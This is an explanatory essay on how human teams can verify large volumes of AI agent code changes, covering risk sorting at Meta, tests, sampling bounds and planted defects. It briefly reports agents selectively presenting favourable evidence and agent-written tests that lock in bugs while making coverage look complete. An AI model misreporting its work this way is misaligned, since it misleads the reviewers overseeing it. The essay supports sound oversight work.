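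In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people think checking work is easier than producing it because they have in mind problems that happen to be easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one that obviously does.

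Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano thought a meaningful chance of catching problems was enough for delegating work. He added that once someone points out a security flaw, others can usually confirm it. Another commenter noted that confirming one flaw is much easier than showing that there are no others.

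The experiments on silent defects fit that last point. Almost none of the participants fixed the error with back-to-back classes, though anyone could confirm it in seconds once someone mentioned it. Christiano's rule is still useful, because it lets a reviewer reject work for being hard to check, even if it might be correct.

However, all of this compares checking with producing the same work by hand. An agent can write a change in minutes, so review may take longer than writing even when it is no harder than before.

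### Sorting by risk

The most direct way to read less is to decide which changes can go unread. Many practitioners recommend this, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. One said, "The goal isn't to put human eyes on all the code." The paper used AI models to label the themes in a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, then manually developed a theory of how AI affects review. One of the theory's propositions is that requiring human approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes reduces delay.

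These are opinions about review, and the researchers warn that AI may have written some of the texts and that early adopters and vendors are overrepresented. They turned to opinions partly because data from GitHub were hard to interpret. In their own sample, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the 14% typical of human-written ones by early 2026. But agents' work got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the researchers counted the developer who had instructed the agent as a reviewer.

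Meta has tried sorting code changes by risk on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Meta built it after changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

An AI-written change must pass several checks to merge without human review. Many of these changes come from a "runbook", a stored set of instructions for one kind of routine task, such as deleting unused code. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people must have rejected few of its changes. Next, a model trained to predict which changes will cause incidents gives the change a risk score. A change from a trusted runbook must score in the safest half, and one from any other AI source must score in the safest 20%. Finally, an AI reviewer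 reads the code and accepts it only if every part fits a list of safe categories and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any check goes to a person, and one that passes them all waits a while before merging so that someone can still reject it.

When changes follow a fixed rule, such as moving every program to a new version of a function, people can approve the rule once. Meta then skips the AI review of each individual change. This may be the most efficient checking in the system, since one careful decision covers every change the rule produces.

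RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when the paper appeared. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one third the rate. But Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so their incident rate would be low no matter who reviewed them.

In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The table applies these rates to 10,000 changes, 50 of which (an invented number) will cause an incident unless someone stops them.

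| | Changes | Will cause incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |

The flagged changes are more than 13 times as dangerous as the rest before anyone reviews them. To find out whether skipping human review adds incidents, Meta would have to assign some eligible changes to human reviewers at random and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random, but they say that experts examined the incidents, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

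With the table's numbers, people who catch 60% of the dangerous changes they read would catch 30 by reading everything and 18 by reading only the flagged changes. That is a lot for a tenth of the reading, but to catch 30 this way they would have to spot every dangerous change in the flagged group, because the other 20 are merged unread.

Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Adams and colleagues say safety did not suffer when Meta loosened its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But they report only one incident rate for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after. They also say RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long as those RADAR handled.

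A sorter also has to identify what is risky, and people and machines may disagree about that. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
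| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The question about AI-written code always came second and mentioned a human explanation, so the effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than measured. But the largest drop was for reorganized code, which is one of the categories Meta's AI reviewer treats as safe. The reviewers seem to doubt that AI-written code leaves behaviour unchanged, and a sorter that trusts the agent's description would miss such changes. A sorter that went by size would also have passed the one-character error in the class schedule.

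### Reading the requirements and the tests

People could also read the requirements and tests instead of the code, and use an automatic check to confirm that the code passes. The requirements for a billing function fit in a few sentences, while the code might be hundreds of lines long. A team can also reuse the tests each time an agent rewrites the function. Zietsman's tests, written from professional rules, caught errors that several AI reviewers had missed.

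This works only if somebody notices what the requirements leave out. If the brief includes approved charges and excludes cancelled ones but omits refunds, an agent can write code that follows the brief and passes its own tests but still overcharges customers. The error may be easier to find in the brief because it is shorter than the code, but a reader still has to think of refunds. Writing requirements precisely enough to prevent this can also take as long as writing the code.

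Agent-written tests need particular care. Suppose an agent runs its faulty billing function on a member with an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50. The function returns 50, so the agent writes a test that expects 50, and the test passes. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail and make the correction look like the mistake. One respondent in Rahman and colleagues' study used to skim new tests but now examines them with "maximum scrutiny", because AI-written ones often miss critical cases "while making coverage look perfect".

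A quick way to check a test for a bug fix is to run it on the old code. If it passes there too, it doesn't detect the bug. Some respondents asked to see that the test fails before the change and passes after it.

The direct evidence on whether people can judge such short statements is discouraging. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers missed about half of the wrong assertions. Machine-checked proofs have the same weakness, since a person still has to judge the statement being proved.

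Reading less code may also have a longer-term drawback. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that when reviewers concentrate on intent and architecture, their team understands less of its own code, even if they review attentively. One practitioner compared this kind of review to tasting the dish without reviewing the recipe. The effect is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

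### Smaller changes with evidence attached

If people do have to read the code, its author can make each check easier. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 67% of reviewers wanted AI-written changes to pass the tests before they started reviewing, and 57% wanted a clear description. A vague or generic AI-written description would make 65% postpone or skip a review, and 51% would do so for a very large change that the author had not divided up. Putting off such reviews is close to Christiano's advice to send back anything that is hard to check.

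Smaller changes probably help with delay and confusion more than with detection, judging by di Biase and colleagues' experiment.

The right evidence depends on the type of change, and a third of the survey's usable suggestions for team rules were about matching the two. One reviewer wanted a database change to come with the database's plan for running the new query, the size of the table used for testing, and a note on how to undo the change. Another wanted screen reader results for a change meant to help blind users. A reviewer can look at evidence like this in a few minutes, whereas working out the same facts from the code might take an hour.

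The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that ordinary documents will start to come with evidence too. He imagines a blog post that opens with a checklist showing that several AI models have confirmed that its facts are accurate, its logic is consistent and its central idea is new. He says he would be more likely to read such a post.

A checklist like that would save time, but a tick is much weaker evidence than a result the reader can reproduce. AI reviewers often miss the same errors, so ticks from three of them may be little more reliable than a tick from one. An agent can also report only the evidence that favors it, as the agents in Epoch AI's study did when they reported the best of many nearly identical training runs. It is therefore better to ask for the command that produced a result than for a screenshot, and to rerun a few of those commands without telling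 the author which.

### What a clean sample shows

Another option is to read a random sample of the changes carefully and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a share r of all changes is defective. A randomly chosen change is clean with probability 1 − r, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the defect rate at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

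**(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost equal to −r, which leaves:

**r ≈ 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and said it holds for samples of more than 30. The table assumes each check takes ten minutes.

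| Random changes checked, all clean | Upper bound on the defect rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

Sampling lets people check more work without reading more, because the bound on the defect rate hardly depends on the total volume. A sample of 300 clean changes supports the same 1% bound whether the agents produced 10,000 changes or a million. But that bound allows up to 100 defective changes in the first case and up to 10,000 in the second.

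The bound is a cautious upper limit on the defect rate, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in further calculations can lead to bad decisions. They recommend combining the sample with whatever else is known. For example, if 0.5% of an agent's earlier changes were defective and that rate hasn't changed, a sample of 300 would still contain no defects about 22% of the time, so one clean sample doesn't prove that the agent has improved.

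Sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of an agent's changes handle dates wrongly, 300 random changes will contain about 15 examples, and the team can correct the agent's instructions and search for the rest. Sampling is nearly useless for catching rare, serious failures. In the earlier example of one serious security failure per 5,000 changes, a month's 10,000 changes contain two. A sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including either, and the team accepts the other 9,700 changes unread whatever it finds in the sample. For changes that could do serious harm, sorting by risk makes more sense.

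Reviewers can combine the two methods by reading every flagged change and a random sample of the others, to see what the sorter misses. But only 0.22% of the unflagged changes in the Meta example cause incidents, and finding no problems in a sample of 300 wouldn't be enough to distinguish that rate from one four times as high.

All these numbers assume that the reader would notice every defect in the sample. If the reader notices only a share p of them, the bound becomes:

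**r ≈ 3 / (n × p)**

With the 39% success rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, 300 changes that look clean would support a bound of 2.6% instead of 1%. For a defect as hard to spot as the back-to-back classes one, which one participant in twelve fixed, the bound would be 12%. If the reader could never recognize some kind of defect, no sample would be large enough to bound how often it occurs.

### Planting known defects

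A team can estimate p by hiding known defects among the changes and counting how many its reviewers find. Harlan Mills proposed the technique in 1972 to estimate how many errors a program contained, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). Suppose someone plants 20 defects, and the reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 30 real ones. If they found 60% of the real defects too, there were 50, and 20 of those remain.

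With so few planted defects, the estimate is very rough. Finding 12 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, so between 7 and 53 real defects could remain.

For years, airports have used a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to press a button on seeing the threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bag images contained a planted threat.

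To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners find real prohibited items, the researchers compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the planted images were probably too easy. An earlier study found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

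Luck has a large effect on an individual's score. Each screener had to be tested on about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the end of the study the number had risen to 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all of the images and their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues recommend higher reliability than this when the score affects someone's job.

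Code reviewers handle far fewer items than baggage screeners. If 3% of changes contain a planted defect, someone who reviews 20 changes a week would need more than three years to see 100 planted defects. Ten reviewers could reach that number together in about four months, so a company can use planted defects to measure how well a team reviews but would learn very little about any one member. The method is more practical for AI reviewers, which can review 100 changes with planted defects in an afternoon, or for permission prompts, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

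Planted defects can also keep people alert, because reviewers encounter defects more often and get prompt feedback. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes a related way to test whether an AI assistant helps reviewers. Researchers can deliberately make an AI system's answers worse and measure how well people notice with and without the assistant.

Unlike a missed picture of a gun, which harms no one, a planted code defect that nobody catches could end up in the product. A planted security hole would do as much damage there as an accidental one. The team would need to automatically block every planted change from merging, even after a reviewer has approved it.

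The hardest part is choosing realistic defects to plant. People tend to plant faults that are simple to define, and the 2010 spreadsheet paper cites evidence that the method has estimated the number of easy errors well but the number of difficult ones badly. A company could reuse real defects that its own reviewers once missed, but it would still learn nothing about kinds of defects that nobody there has ever discovered.

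The capture-recapture method that Porter and colleagues tried at Lucent estimates the number of defects from the overlap between independent reviewers' lists, so nobody has to plant any. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a useful estimate. Most teams couldn't spare four people to review every change, but they might be able to for a small random sample.
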